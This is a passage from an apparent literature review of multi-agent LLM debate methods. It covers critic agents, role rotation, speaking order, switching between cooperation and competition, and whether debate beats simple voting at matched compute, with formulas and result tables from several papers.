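Where the paper does give a number for the critic's accuracy in detecting errors, it uses the precision of the answers after the exchange, which is part of the outcome that the condition should predict. The formula also covers only the cells that the generator had already flagged, so it can explain why precision rose from 27.9% to 68.5%, but not why the share of faulty cells found rose from 17.2% to 44.1%.

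The 19 comparisons come from eight papers, and Parmar and colleagues give no rule for how they chose them. They print ten of the comparisons but omit the generators' initial accuracy, which the condition depends on. Several comparisons don't involve a critic of this kind. For instance, Du and colleagues' arithmetic experiment had three equal peers, and Khan and colleagues' had two debaters and a judge. Parmar and colleagues also concede that some tasks the condition marked as suitable showed no benefit, and those are false positives in the usual sense. They seem to mean instead that no task marked as unsuitable showed a significant benefit.

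The critic lowered scores by 6.3 points on workflows where the single agent had scored at least 95%, and raised them by 3.2 points where that agent had scored below 60%. The condition predicts this pattern, but chance is a simpler possible explanation, because tasks selected for an unusually high first score tend to score lower the next time, and those selected for an unusually low one tend to score higher.

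The condition is still useful for deciding what to measure. A team could run the critic on a sample of tasks with known answers and count how many answers it repairs and spoils. Reitich tested this approach on arithmetic problems. When Mistral read Llama's solutions, the repair and spoil rates from one sample predicted accuracy on a fresh sample to within about 0.8 points on average. When the new problems were all of one difficulty level, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Measuring the rates separately for each difficulty level roughly halved that error.

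### Critics that guide a search

Some systems test every proposal and keep the best result so far, so a bad suggestion can't spoil a good answer, but it can still waste a turn. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this waste in *The Critic Can Hurt* by having models search for a good machine-learning method for a dataset.

Each search could try eight of the 96 combinations of model type, data preparation and settings. In every round, the critic read the results so far, commented on them and named the next combination to try. The baseline chose combinations at random. The score was the chosen method's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

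With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. The typical loss was about 0.03, but on one dataset the score fell from 0.93 to 0.68. On that dataset, the model found a good method in the first round and praised it in every later round, but kept proposing worse ones. Even a perfect guide would have improved on random choice by less than 0.01.

Whether the errors were random or consistently biased mattered more than how many there were. When Du, Liu and colleagues replaced a good guide's suggestions with random ones, the search lost less than 0.005 on every dataset, even with all of them replaced. When they used deliberately bad suggestions instead, the search usually held up until 60% to 90% of rounds had one. Consistent bias does more harm because it keeps the search away from the best options, whereas random suggestions can still find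 good ones by chance.

They capture this in a simple model. With probability $q$, the critic picks the best of $m$ random candidates, which is worth $m$ random tries. With probability $\beta$, it wastes the round, and otherwise it picks at random. The expected value of a round, counted in random tries, is

$$qm + (1 - q - \beta) = 1 + q(m-1) - \beta,$$

so the critic can beat random search only if $q(m-1) > \beta$. Meeting the condition isn't enough, however. Suppose half of all candidates are good, $q$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3, and $m$ is 3. The left side is 0.6, twice the right, but the critic finds a good candidate in only 46% of rounds, compared with 50% for random choice.

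Stronger critics did less harm, though the harm did not fall steadily with model size. A model with 14 billion parameters stayed within 0.012 of random search on all six datasets in this comparison, while Llama-3.3-70B scored below random search on five of them, by up to 0.031. The 8B model's harm almost disappeared on three datasets when the search had 250 combinations and 20 rounds. It was also absent or negligible in five other settings, including forecasting and document retrieval.

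A simple safeguard worked about as well as a trained detector. If the critic's last suggestion hadn't improved the best result, the safeguard made the next choice at random. Across six datasets, it turned an average loss of 0.005 into a negligible gain.

The title overstates what the experiment can show about critics. A single model call both wrote the comments and chose the next combination, and the baseline used no language model. The comparison therefore tests whether a model searches better than chance, but it can't separate the effect of the model's criticism from the effect of its choices.

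### Training critics to correct the generators

Prompted critics have no direct incentive to repair more than they spoil. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, tried to train one in, using a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Three generators answer a maths problem separately. Three critics then read all their answers, and each writes an updated one. Apart from a term that favours shorter answers, a critic's training signal is

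$$2\,(\text{correct} - a_G),$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and $a_G$ is the share of generators that were right. A critic that is right when all the generators are wrong gets +2. If it is wrong when they are all right, it gets −2, and if it repeats an answer they all had right, it gets nothing.

The trained agents scored 41.9% across five maths benchmarks, compared with 39.9% for untrained copies of the model in the same roles. The critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, up from 18.5% without training. But the critics' answers were on average only 5.2 points more accurate than the generators', which suggests that the critics also spoiled many right answers, though Pulici and colleagues don't report how many.

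It is also unclear whether the special signal caused the improvement. Critics trained with an ordinary reward for correct answers reached 41.1%, and the 0.8-point difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.095$). There is a theoretical reason to expect a small difference, since the subtracted term $a_G$ doesn't depend on what the critic writes. In the basic form of this training, subtracting such a term can change how noisy learning is but not its average direction.

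The system generated about 33,800 tokens per question, and Pulici and colleagues didn't compare it with a single agent or a majority vote given the same number of tokens.

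## Does it help to rotate roles or switch between cooperation and competition?

Switching between cooperation and competition has helped when the agents had a good signal of which one the discussion needed. Without that signal, switching did no better than a fixed protocol and sometimes worse. Almost nothing is known about whether rotating roles helps, because there doesn't seem to be a good test of rotation during a discussion.

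Role rotation is easy to confuse with changing the speaking order or switching modes. In role rotation, agents trade jobs, so this round's critic may write the next round's answer. Changing the speaking order alters only whose message comes first. Mode switching changes the agents' instructions, for instance from challenging the other agents to building on points of agreement.

### Exchanging roles

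The clearest evidence on role exchange comes from training. *Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CORY, which trains two copies of a model together. One copy, the pioneer, answers a query alone. The other, the observer, receives the query and the pioneer's answer before it generates its own. The copies swap roles periodically, and both receive the sum of the two answers' scores as their reward, so neither gains by opposing the other.

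An observer that always sees another answer first during training may come to depend on it, yet each copy has to be able to work alone afterwards. Swapping roles addresses this by giving both copies practice at each.

Training of this kind also has to keep a model close to its original behaviour, because a model that chases a score too hard can end up with distorted, one-sided output. Each copy therefore maximises roughly

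$$r - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the shared reward, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's choice of words has drifted from the original's.

Ma, Hu and colleagues tested role exchange by training two copies of GPT-2-Large, a small and very old model, to continue film reviews on a positive note. When the researchers removed only the exchange, both copies still earned good scores but drifted much further from the original model. So role exchange made training more stable without clearly raising the score. That benefit can't carry over directly to a discussion between prompted agents, because their underlying models don't change.

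A good test of rotation during a discussion would run the same group of agents on the same questions twice, once with a permanent critic and once with a different agent as critic each round. It would then count how many wrong answers each version corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. Systems such as Courtroom-FND, in which the two sides swap roles, show only that a protocol can include rotation, not that rotation improves the answers.

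*Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) studied a question related to rotation, which model should play which role. Candidate models write a trial contribution for a role, and an evaluator scores both the reasoning and how well the contribution fulfils the role. In one case, a candidate for the negative side agreed with the affirmative side's wrong answer and received a low score, while another candidate pointed out the error. If models differ this much in their ability to oppose, rotating roles in a mixed-model group will sooner or later make a poor critic the critic.

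When all the agents run the same model, rotating roles changes only the history each agent brings to its role. An agent attacking an answer it wrote one round earlier might find the answer's weak points quickly, or it might just repeat its earlier reasoning.

### Speaking order

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of agent order under Du and colleagues' protocol, mostly with ten agents and one round of exchange. An agent's position is its place in the list of answers that the others read before revising their own.

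Fixed and random order didn't differ significantly in accuracy over 20 repeated runs on logic and geometry puzzles with two Qwen2.5 models. This is unsurprising because a fixed order that ignores the answers is one of the possible random orders.

Placing the agents with the correct answer last raised accuracy by up to 22 points according to the paper's abstract, and by 24.4 points in the most favourable result. This ordering requires the answer key, so the experiment measures a bias in the models and doesn't offer a usable protocol. On three questions, Zhang and colleagues showed an agent a block of correct solutions and a block of wrong ones, and its answer tended to follow whichever block came last.

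Their substitute for real use is called Multi-Agent Debate Consistency (MADC). It puts the most widely shared answer last, on the assumption that this answer is probably correct. If $V_i$ is agent $i$'s current answer, the agent's score is

$$\sum_{k \neq i} P(V_i = V_k).$$

When every agent has given a definite answer, an agent's score is the number of other agents that agree with it. Before each exchange, the harness sorts the agents from lowest score to highest.

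In the Alice's hill example, agents A and B both answer 2 and each score 1, while agent C gives the correct answer, 1.5, and scores 0. MADC would list C's answer first, where it carries the least weight. The method gives extra influence to the answer that already has the most votes, which helps only when the majority is right.

The table shows some of the results, including the three tests on which MADC gained most over the usual order.

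| Model and test | Self-consistency | Usual order | MADC | Correct answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, logic | 86.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometry | 74.0% | 65.2% | 74.8% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic | 60.2% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, logic | 82.4% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 90.4% |

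Across all nine models and three tests, the published scores imply an average gain of 2.3 points for MADC and 7.8 points for placing the correct answer last. MADC's three largest gains came where discussion had done much worse than self-consistency, and they brought accuracy back to roughly the level of a simple vote, as one would expect from a method that pulls the discussion towards the majority's first answer. MADC beat self-consistency in 21 of the 27 comparisons, but usually by only about a point. Where it won by a large margin, discussion in the usual order already beat self-consistency by most of that margin.

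When agents speak in turn, the advantage shifts to the first speaker. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one stronger agent with two copies of a weaker one. The agents took turns for four rounds, each reading everything written so far, and a vote decided the answer. The experiment tested ten pairs of models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral families on about 800 multiple-choice questions.

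| Set-up | Accuracy | Stronger agent's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 41.3% | |
| Stronger model alone | 62.3% | |
| Group, stronger agent last | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Group, stronger agent first | 68.8% | 79.8% |

Influence is the share of questions on which the group chose the stronger model's answer. It is calculated only over questions where the two models had disagreed when each answered alone and the group chose one of their two answers.

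The two studies are compatible, because a model can favour the last item in a list and still be swayed by the first message in a conversation. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents working alone wrote all the answers in the list, and only the order of the answers varied. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, only the first speaker answered alone, and its message influenced everything the others wrote.

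Accuracy changed much less than influence. About 45% of the questions counted towards the influence measure, so a 21-point shift means the stronger model's answer won on roughly 9 more questions in every 100. Accuracy rose by only 2.3 points because the stronger model was often wrong too, and its answer sometimes replaced a correct one.

Xu and colleagues also tried to help a stronger agent that spoke last by telling it to be less agreeable. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.1%, still slightly lower than when it spoke first. Also telling the weaker agents to be more agreeable gave the stronger agent even more influence but lowered accuracy to 67.2%, presumably because the weaker agents stopped defending some correct answers.

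A designer who knows which model is stronger can let it speak first. When nobody knows, a random order at least avoids giving the same model the advantage every time. Order may matter less in longer exchanges on questions of opinion. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. Early on, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

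A protocol can also adjust the speaking order during a debate. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, March 2026) compared several protocols while holding the models and prompts fixed. Over two rounds, three agents running on models with 3 to 21 billion parameters estimated the effect of 20 events on inflation. In the adaptive protocol, a judge ranked the agents after the first round. The ranking influenced the speaking order in the second round, and the lowest-ranked agent had to stay silent.

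The measure of success was convergence, defined as

$$1 - \frac{\text{variance of the forecasts in the last round}}{\text{variance of the forecasts in the first round}},$$

with negative values counted as 0. The adaptive protocol scored 0.29 higher than the same protocol without ranking and silencing, a clearly significant difference. The ordinary protocol scored only 0.03 higher than agents that never read one another, which could easily be chance.

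This is weak evidence for adaptive ordering. Agents in these two protocols read only messages from the previous round, so the order of speakers in the second and final round could hardly affect what anyone wrote. The effect more likely comes from the silencing, which can change the measure by itself. Suppose the first forecasts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 points of inflation. If the agent that forecast 0.6 falls silent and the last round counts only those who spoke, the variance drops by more than 90% even though no agent changed its forecast. The study also measured agreement, not accuracy, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams showed how far the two can diverge.

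### From argument to agreement on a schedule

The simplest form of mode switching is to tell all the agents to argue first and cooperate later. This can only work if the instructions change what the agents do, and they do seem to. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models changed their verdicts less often and agreed much less often when their instructions put convincing the opponent first. Instructions that gave agreement the same weight as correctness made them change their verdicts more often, but didn't make them agree more often.

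*SocraSynth* (2024) was an early attempt to control how adversarial a debate is, using a numerical "contentiousness" setting that started at 0.9 and fell to 0.3. GPT-4 stressed the risks of gene editing at high settings and took counterarguments into account at lower ones.

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, turned this setting into a schedule and tested what it contributes. Two agents on different models discuss a case, and each gives a probability for every diagnosis it is considering. At 0.9 their instructions tell them to challenge aggressively, and at 0.5 to build on points of agreement. The harness lowers the setting when progress stalls:

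$$c_{t+1} = \max(0,\; c_t - \alpha_I\, s_I - \alpha_D\, s_D).$$

Here $c_t$ is the contentiousness in round $t$. The flag $s_I$ is 1 if the agents' combined view has hardly become more certain in recent rounds, and $s_D$ is 1 if their disagreement has stopped shrinking. Each flag is otherwise 0. The constants $\alpha_I$ and $\alpha_D$ set the size of each step. The harness also filters out poorly supported arguments, by a standard that rises as the discussion goes on.

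One patient had a high fever, a rash and pain behind the eyes. In the first round, at 0.9, GPT-4o gave dengue fever a 60% chance, while Gemini 1.5 Pro named only broad categories such as viral infection. At 0.7, Gemini named dengue and gave it a 50% chance. At 0.5, both models gave dengue, the correct diagnosis, a 60% chance, and the discussion ended.

The main test used 1,500 cases with only the symptoms given and no list of possible answers. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

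| Version | Correct first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Full system, contentiousness lowered on schedule | 77.8% |
| Contentiousness held high | 73.9% |
| Contentiousness held low | 71.8% |
| Schedule kept, evidence filter removed | 72.6% |
| Self-consistency, 20 samples | 74.7% |
| Liang and colleagues' debate | 74.1% |

The first three rows are the most direct test of mode switching in this literature, because the rest of the system stays the same. Gaps of 4 to 6 points on 1,500 cases are probably not due to chance. The scheduled version scored above self-consistency, while both fixed versions scored below it. But the evidence filter mattered about as much as the schedule, so a designer who copied only the schedule might see no gain over a simple vote.

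There are some reasons to be cautious about Chang and Chang's results. They tuned the schedule in advance on separate cases from the same source. They report 18,400 "generation tokens" per case for their system and 128,600 for self-consistency, but these counts may exclude what the agents read. Their scores are also slightly inconsistent, since GPT-4o alone scores 73.4% in one comparison and the best single model scores 72.1% in another.

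In a second test, the two agents started from opposing partisan positions and rated the political slant of 619 news articles about scandals. The score was the average distance of the final rating from neutral. It was 0.12 with the schedule, 0.31 when contentiousness stayed high, and 0.26 when it stayed low. This is weaker evidence, because agents who start on opposite sides and compromise will end up near the middle whether or not the article is neutral.

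### Choosing the mode from the state of the discussion

A schedule moves in one direction. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyze–Compose–Execute*, let each agent choose again in every round. Two debaters answer a question and list the points of their explanation. An observer that takes no part in the debate reports whether the answers match, whether the explanations are similar, and which points they share or dispute. It also decides when to stop. Each debater then picks one action for its own answer and one towards the other debater:

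- For its own answer, it can adapt (change it using the other's response), revise (rework it independently) or retain (keep it).
- Towards the other debater, it can comment or withhold comment.

If the answers and explanations match, a debater might adjust a few details and not comment. If they conflict, it might rework its answer on its own or object openly. Suppose one debater answers 2 to the question about Alice's hill and the other answers 1.5. The observer could report that only one explanation accounts for the time spent on each leg. The debater that answered 2 might then revise its answer, while the other keeps its answer and comments on the mistake.

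On 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic, arithmetic and commonsense questions, the system averaged 61.0% with GPT-3.5-turbo. The best cooperative baseline, a round-table discussion with votes weighted by confidence, averaged 52.5%, and Liang and colleagues' competitive protocol averaged 52.1%. The system scored highest on 17 of the 23 tasks.

Gu and colleagues tested the system with parts removed on four of the tasks. The table shows averages calculated from their scores and includes the fixed protocols for comparison.

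| Version | Average on four tasks |
|---|---|
| Debaters choose, with the observer's analysis | 52.8% |
| Debaters choose, without the analysis | 39.8% |
| Actions chosen at random | 33.9% |
| Fixed cooperation (Du and colleagues) | 40.8% |
| Fixed competition (Liang and colleagues) | 39.5% |

Switching at random did worse than either fixed protocol. Debaters that chose for themselves without the observer's report did about as well as the fixed protocols, so the freedom to switch helped little by itself, and nearly all the gain depended on the report.

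However, the report might help without any switching. It shows each debater exactly where the two explanations differ, which would also be useful under fixed cooperation, but no version tested this. The largest gain, on multi-step arithmetic, may not be entirely due to switching either. The system scored 65.9% and the best baseline 36.2%, but the debaters had to set out their explanations point by point, while the experiments otherwise avoided prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the gain may therefore come from writing out the steps.

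The advantage also shrank with a better model. On the four tasks in the table, the lead over each task's best baseline averaged 10.6 points with GPT-3.5-turbo and 5.5 points with GPT-4. Both models are now old, and the main comparison had no single-agent or self-consistency baseline.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Multi-Agent Collaboration via Approximate Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Social Simulation*, based the choice on how capable each agent believes the others to be. Their system is called BEACOF. In every round, an agent chooses cooperation, competition or a mixture of the two. A coordinating agent estimates how much each choice would pay off, predicts what the others will choose, and scores every message. The other agents then update their beliefs about the writer:

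$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_{\text{old}}\, b_{\text{old}} + w\, e}{w_{\text{old}} + w}.$$

Here $b$ is the estimate of the writer's ability, $e$ is the new score, and the weights $w_{\text{old}}$ and $w$ reflect confidence in each. If an agent rates a colleague at 0.5 with weight 1, and the coordinator scores the colleague's message at 0.2 with weight 2, the estimate falls to $(0.5 + 0.4)/3 = 0.3$. In one medical example, two agents agreed on a wrong diagnosis. The second agent then lowered its estimate of the first agent's ability and switched from cooperation to the mixture, and the pair reached the right answer.

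Fang and colleagues compared BEACOF with a cooperative system, CAMEL, and with competitive debate. The medical questions were multiple-choice. In the court task, two agents argued a criminal case, and the F1 score in the table measures how well the system identified the relevant laws.

| Model | Medical: cooperation | Medical: competition | Medical: BEACOF | Laws: cooperation | Laws: competition | Laws: BEACOF |
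|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.2 | 34.5 | 52.2 | 14.3 | 13.4 | 16.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.5 | 31.2 | 55.5 | 24.6 | 36.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.8 | 71.8 | 84.7 | 22.5 | 39.4 | 41.4 |

Competition did badly on the medical questions, and cooperation did badly on the legal ones with the two larger models. BEACOF came close to the better fixed mode or slightly above it in every row. Its small leads could be due to chance, since the tests used 200 medical questions and 100 court cases. The result suggests that switching can protect a user who doesn't know in advance which mode suits a task. A user who already knows would gain little from switching and might get slightly worse results. On the length of prison sentences, for instance, competition beat BEACOF with both larger models (50.3% against 43.0% with Gemma, and 53.7% against 49.9% with Qwen).

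The quality of the signal also mattered here. When Fang and colleagues removed the beliefs from the Llama version and let agents choose by immediate payoff alone, the score on laws fell from 16.9 to 10.6, below both fixed systems.

### How much does the outside verifier contribute?

In the last two systems, language models judge the state of the discussion without outside help. *Adaptive Coopetition* (Huang, Miin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate verifier, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions. Three agents, running on DeepSeek-V3, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-4o, each add one step per round, and the verifier scores every partial solution.

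Each agent then decides for itself whether to collaborate or compete. An agent that collaborates takes the other agents' highest-scoring partial solution and combines it with its own. One that competes asks the agent with the best average score to criticise its work. The decision follows a rule for the "bandit problem", named after slot machines, in which a player has to balance using the machine that has paid best against trying the others. The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

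$$Q(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(a)}}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the average change in the verifier's score after action $a$, $N(a)$ is how many times the agent has taken that action, and $N$ is the total number of actions. Huang and colleagues set $C$ to about 1.22.

Suppose an agent has collaborated three times, with an average gain of 0.15 in the verifier's score, and competed twice, with no gain. The values are

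$$0.15 + 1.22\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 5}{3}} \approx 1.04 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 + 1.22\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 5}{2}} \approx 1.09,$$

so the agent competes. Collaboration has worked better so far, but the rule gives more weight to the fact that the agent has tried competition less often. With counts this small, the second term usually outweighs the evidence, and the rule mostly keeps the two actions in balance.

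That may explain why the bandit rule barely beat a much simpler one, which told agents to collaborate when the verifier's score was above 0.5 and to compete otherwise. On 1,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, a set of hard mathematics questions, the bandit rule scored 55.70% and the simpler rule 54.08%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap, though the bandit rule was also slightly ahead on samples of 200 and 600 problems.

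The whole system scored 54%, while the baselines (self-correcting single models and groups that always collaborated or always competed) scored between 37% and 44%. The threshold rule also scores about 54%, so the bandit formula accounts for at most a small part of this lead.

The verifier may well explain much of the rest. None of the baselines had it. Besides choosing the mode, it determines whose work an agent reads, so weak partial solutions rarely spread. On 2,000 problems, agents that collaborated switched from a wrong answer to a right one 1,016 times and from right to wrong only 102 times. In Wynn and colleagues' groups, where agents read whatever the others had written, harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones.

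Mixing models accounts for less of the lead. Three copies of DeepSeek-V3 scored 52% under the same protocol, and three copies of Gemma scored 51%. Three copies of GPT-4o scored 42%, which is within the range of the baselines, so the protocol doesn't help every model. The protocol also brought no real gain on an easier set of school problems, where GPT-4o alone scored 92.5% and the system scored 92.6%.

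Huang and colleagues argue that even a crude signal is enough, because by their account the verifier is right less than half the time on these problems. The verifier could still contribute a lot, since it can be unreliable about whether a step is correct and still be useful for ranking partial solutions.

Two comparisons would help separate the effects. In one, a single agent would write several solutions and the same verifier would pick the best. In the other, the group and the verifier would stay the same, but every agent would collaborate in every round. If either came close to 54%, switching would explain little of the result. Huang and colleagues propose another useful test for future work, deliberately degrading the verifier to see how far accuracy falls.

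## Do the gains come from the roles, or from extra computation and different models?

When agents discuss a question without opposing roles, most of their gain over a single agent comes from generating extra answers and taking a vote. Combining different models also helps, but in the largest test, a vote among those models without discussion did slightly better than a discussion among them. It is still unclear whether opposing roles add anything more, because there doesn't seem to be a published experiment that changes only the roles.

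A hybrid can beat a single agent for at least five other reasons:

- It produces more answers, so a correct one is more likely to turn up.
- It uses more tokens, which gives the model more room to reason and check.
- It ends with a vote, which removes mistakes that only a few agents make.
- One agent runs on a stronger model, and the others adopt its answers.
- An outside verifier steers the agents towards good work, as in *Adaptive Coopetition*.

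Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting design choices in any such system, so comparing scores across papers rarely identifies the cause.

### What a vote achieves without discussion

Suppose five agents answer a question independently and each is right 70% of the time. The probability that at least three are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

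The group gains 14 points although no agent has read another's answer.

Shared errors reduce the gain from voting. Suppose that all five agents give the same answer on half of the questions, and that this answer is right 70% of the time. On the other half, they answer independently. The vote is then right about 77% of the time, and half of the gain is lost. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so a group of different models may gain more from the same vote.

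### The sceptical studies

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first broad comparisons of debate protocols with other prompting methods, mostly using GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions. No method scored highest on all seven. On MedQA, Liang and colleagues' debate protocol scored at most 58%, compared with 65% for Medprompt, which asks a question several times with the options in different orders and combines the answers. The debate protocols were also more sensitive to their settings, such as the number of rounds.

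*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) tested five debate protocols on nine benchmarks with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. The baseline was one agent told to think step by step. No protocol did significantly better than the baseline in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and the protocol from Liang and colleagues never did. Self-consistency usually did even better than the baseline.

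Some of this deficit comes from the prompts. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with a plain prompt and 80.7% when told to think step by step. Du and colleagues' protocol scored 74.7%, but its prompts lacked that instruction, and adding it improved performance. Three of the other protocols already had prompts for this kind of reasoning and still rarely beat the single agent.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) most directly separates the effect of voting from the effect of discussion. Five copies of a model answered seven sets of questions, and the researchers compared a vote on these first answers with a vote taken after the agents had read one another's answers and revised their own. The table shows average accuracy when every agent read all the others' answers.

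| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The first vote used less computation and scored higher. For Qwen, however, the vote's lead over two rounds of discussion came entirely from two maths tests, where it scored 99% against 76% and 94% against 89%. On the other five tests, discussion scored an average of 1.3 points higher. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents, the two methods scored within about two points of each other on all four benchmarks.

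Changing how the scoring program finds answers can also reverse such a comparison. When Choi and colleagues told Qwen to put its final answer to the school maths problems in a fixed format, the first vote scored 94% and discussion 89%. When they extracted answers with Du and colleagues' earlier method, the first vote scored 67% and discussion 75%. Some of the gains in older papers may therefore come from discussion making answers easier for a program to find.

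*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies, including these three. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a baseline of one answer generated without randomness. The lead disappeared in 53 of them when the baseline could sample repeatedly. Some lead remained in the other 70, but this doesn't prove that communication helped unless the baseline had at least as much computation. If a baseline does equally well with less computation, that is enough to rule out a gain from communication.

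### Equal answers or equal tokens?

Researchers often match methods by the number of answers, which favours discussion because it ignores the cost of reading. Let $K$ agents talk for $T$ rounds, each reading the others' latest messages, and let $r$ be the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes itself. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the discussion uses as many tokens as

$$KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

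independent samples. Five agents over three rounds write 15 answers. If $r$ is 0.8, a vote with the same number of tokens could use 47.

With the same number of tokens, Llama-3.1-8B agents in discussion scored 1.5 points below self-consistency on MMLU-Pro. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. In its model, each token used for reading leaves one fewer for reasoning, so discussion can do better only if the other agents' messages raise the best accuracy an agent could reach.

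Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a hidden-profile task, where agents have more reason to communicate because each holds different evidence. The agents, which ran on an 8-billion-parameter model, did worse than random guessing among four options and worse than a control group that read messages with mismatched content. Having a reason to communicate evidently didn't ensure that they communicated well.

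### Why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which an agent's belief works like a count of votes. Let $a$ be the weight behind the correct answer and $b$ the weight behind all the others, so the agent answers correctly with probability $p = a/(a+b)$. It then reads $n$ answers and adds each one to its count. If those answers are also right with probability $p$, its expected new belief in the correct answer is

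$$\frac{a + np}{a + b + n} = p.$$

An agent may happen to read mostly good or mostly bad answers, but on average its accuracy stays the same. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- Agents count answers and ignore the reasoning behind them.
- They give right and wrong answers equal weight.
- The answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own.

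The third assumption fits copies of one model that all read one another, but not a weak agent that reads a stronger one. The weak agent can improve, but if all agents hold their beliefs equally firmly, the stronger agent gets worse by the same amount and the group's average belief still doesn't change.

The result concerns each agent's accuracy, and the group's vote can still get worse. In the earlier example of five agents who are each right 70% of the time, suppose there are only two possible answers and each agent's initial belief carries the weight of one vote. After all the agents count the same five answers, each is still right 70% of the time on average. But a new vote is right only about 78% of the time, down from 84%, because the same sample has influenced all the agents, whether it was mostly right or mostly wrong.

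The data only partly fit the model, which predicts no change in average accuracy across rounds of discussion. Average accuracy hardly moved on several tests, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% after the first round to 40% after the fifth. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, while agents that had been through one round averaged 54%.

To show what could beat a vote, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers. With five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy rose from about 71% to 83%, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote. Without the key, they told agents to keep any answer that matched the majority, or sometimes to adopt the majority's answer. Both rules improved on ordinary discussion, but neither beat the plain vote on average.

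### When discussion can beat a vote

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, accept the martingale as a baseline but dispute that agents always treat right and wrong answers alike. They divide questions into three groups by the agents' first answers. The vote is right on a share $v$. On a share $h$, the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right. On the remaining share $u$, no agent is right. The gain from discussion over the vote is then exactly

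$$h\,r_h + u\,r_u - v\,d,$$

where $r_h$ and $r_u$ are the shares of the two wrong groups that discussion corrects, and $d$ is the share of correct votes that it spoils.

Suppose the vote is right on 75% of questions and at least one agent is right on another 10%. If discussion corrects 40% of that 10%, solves 5% of the remaining 15% and spoils 3% of the correct votes, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. If it instead spoils 7% of the correct votes, accuracy falls by half a point.

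Zhao and colleagues also held the proposed answers fixed and changed only the evidence attached to them. Correct evidence made the model more likely to choose the correct answer, so the model wasn't merely counting answers. The effect seems to depend on the model. Discussion brought little gain over a vote with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain with Qwen3-4B.

With Qwen3-4B, ordinary discussion among four agents over five rounds averaged 74.8% on eight tests, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 samples with a matched budget. But most of the lead came from one set of 60 moral questions, where discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. Across the other seven tests, discussion led by an average of only 0.8 points.

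### Do different models explain the gain?

Different models make different mistakes, so one model in a mixed group may be right where another is wrong. Chen and colleagues, who also report gains for ColMAD at a matched budget, calculated that a perfect judge, who chose the right verdict whenever two models disagreed, would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone. The reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because a perfect judge would also halve the errors of two agents that answered yes-or-no questions by flipping coins.

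Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested the idea by randomly choosing GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B each time an agent wrote. With this mix, Du and colleagues' protocol averaged 76.7% on the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when all agents used GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% when all used Llama. Zhang, Cui and colleagues report this as a 6.4% improvement over the average of the two single-model scores. However, a single GPT-4o-mini agent thinking step by step averaged 77.0%, so a user with access to that model would have gained no accuracy, on average, from the mixed group.

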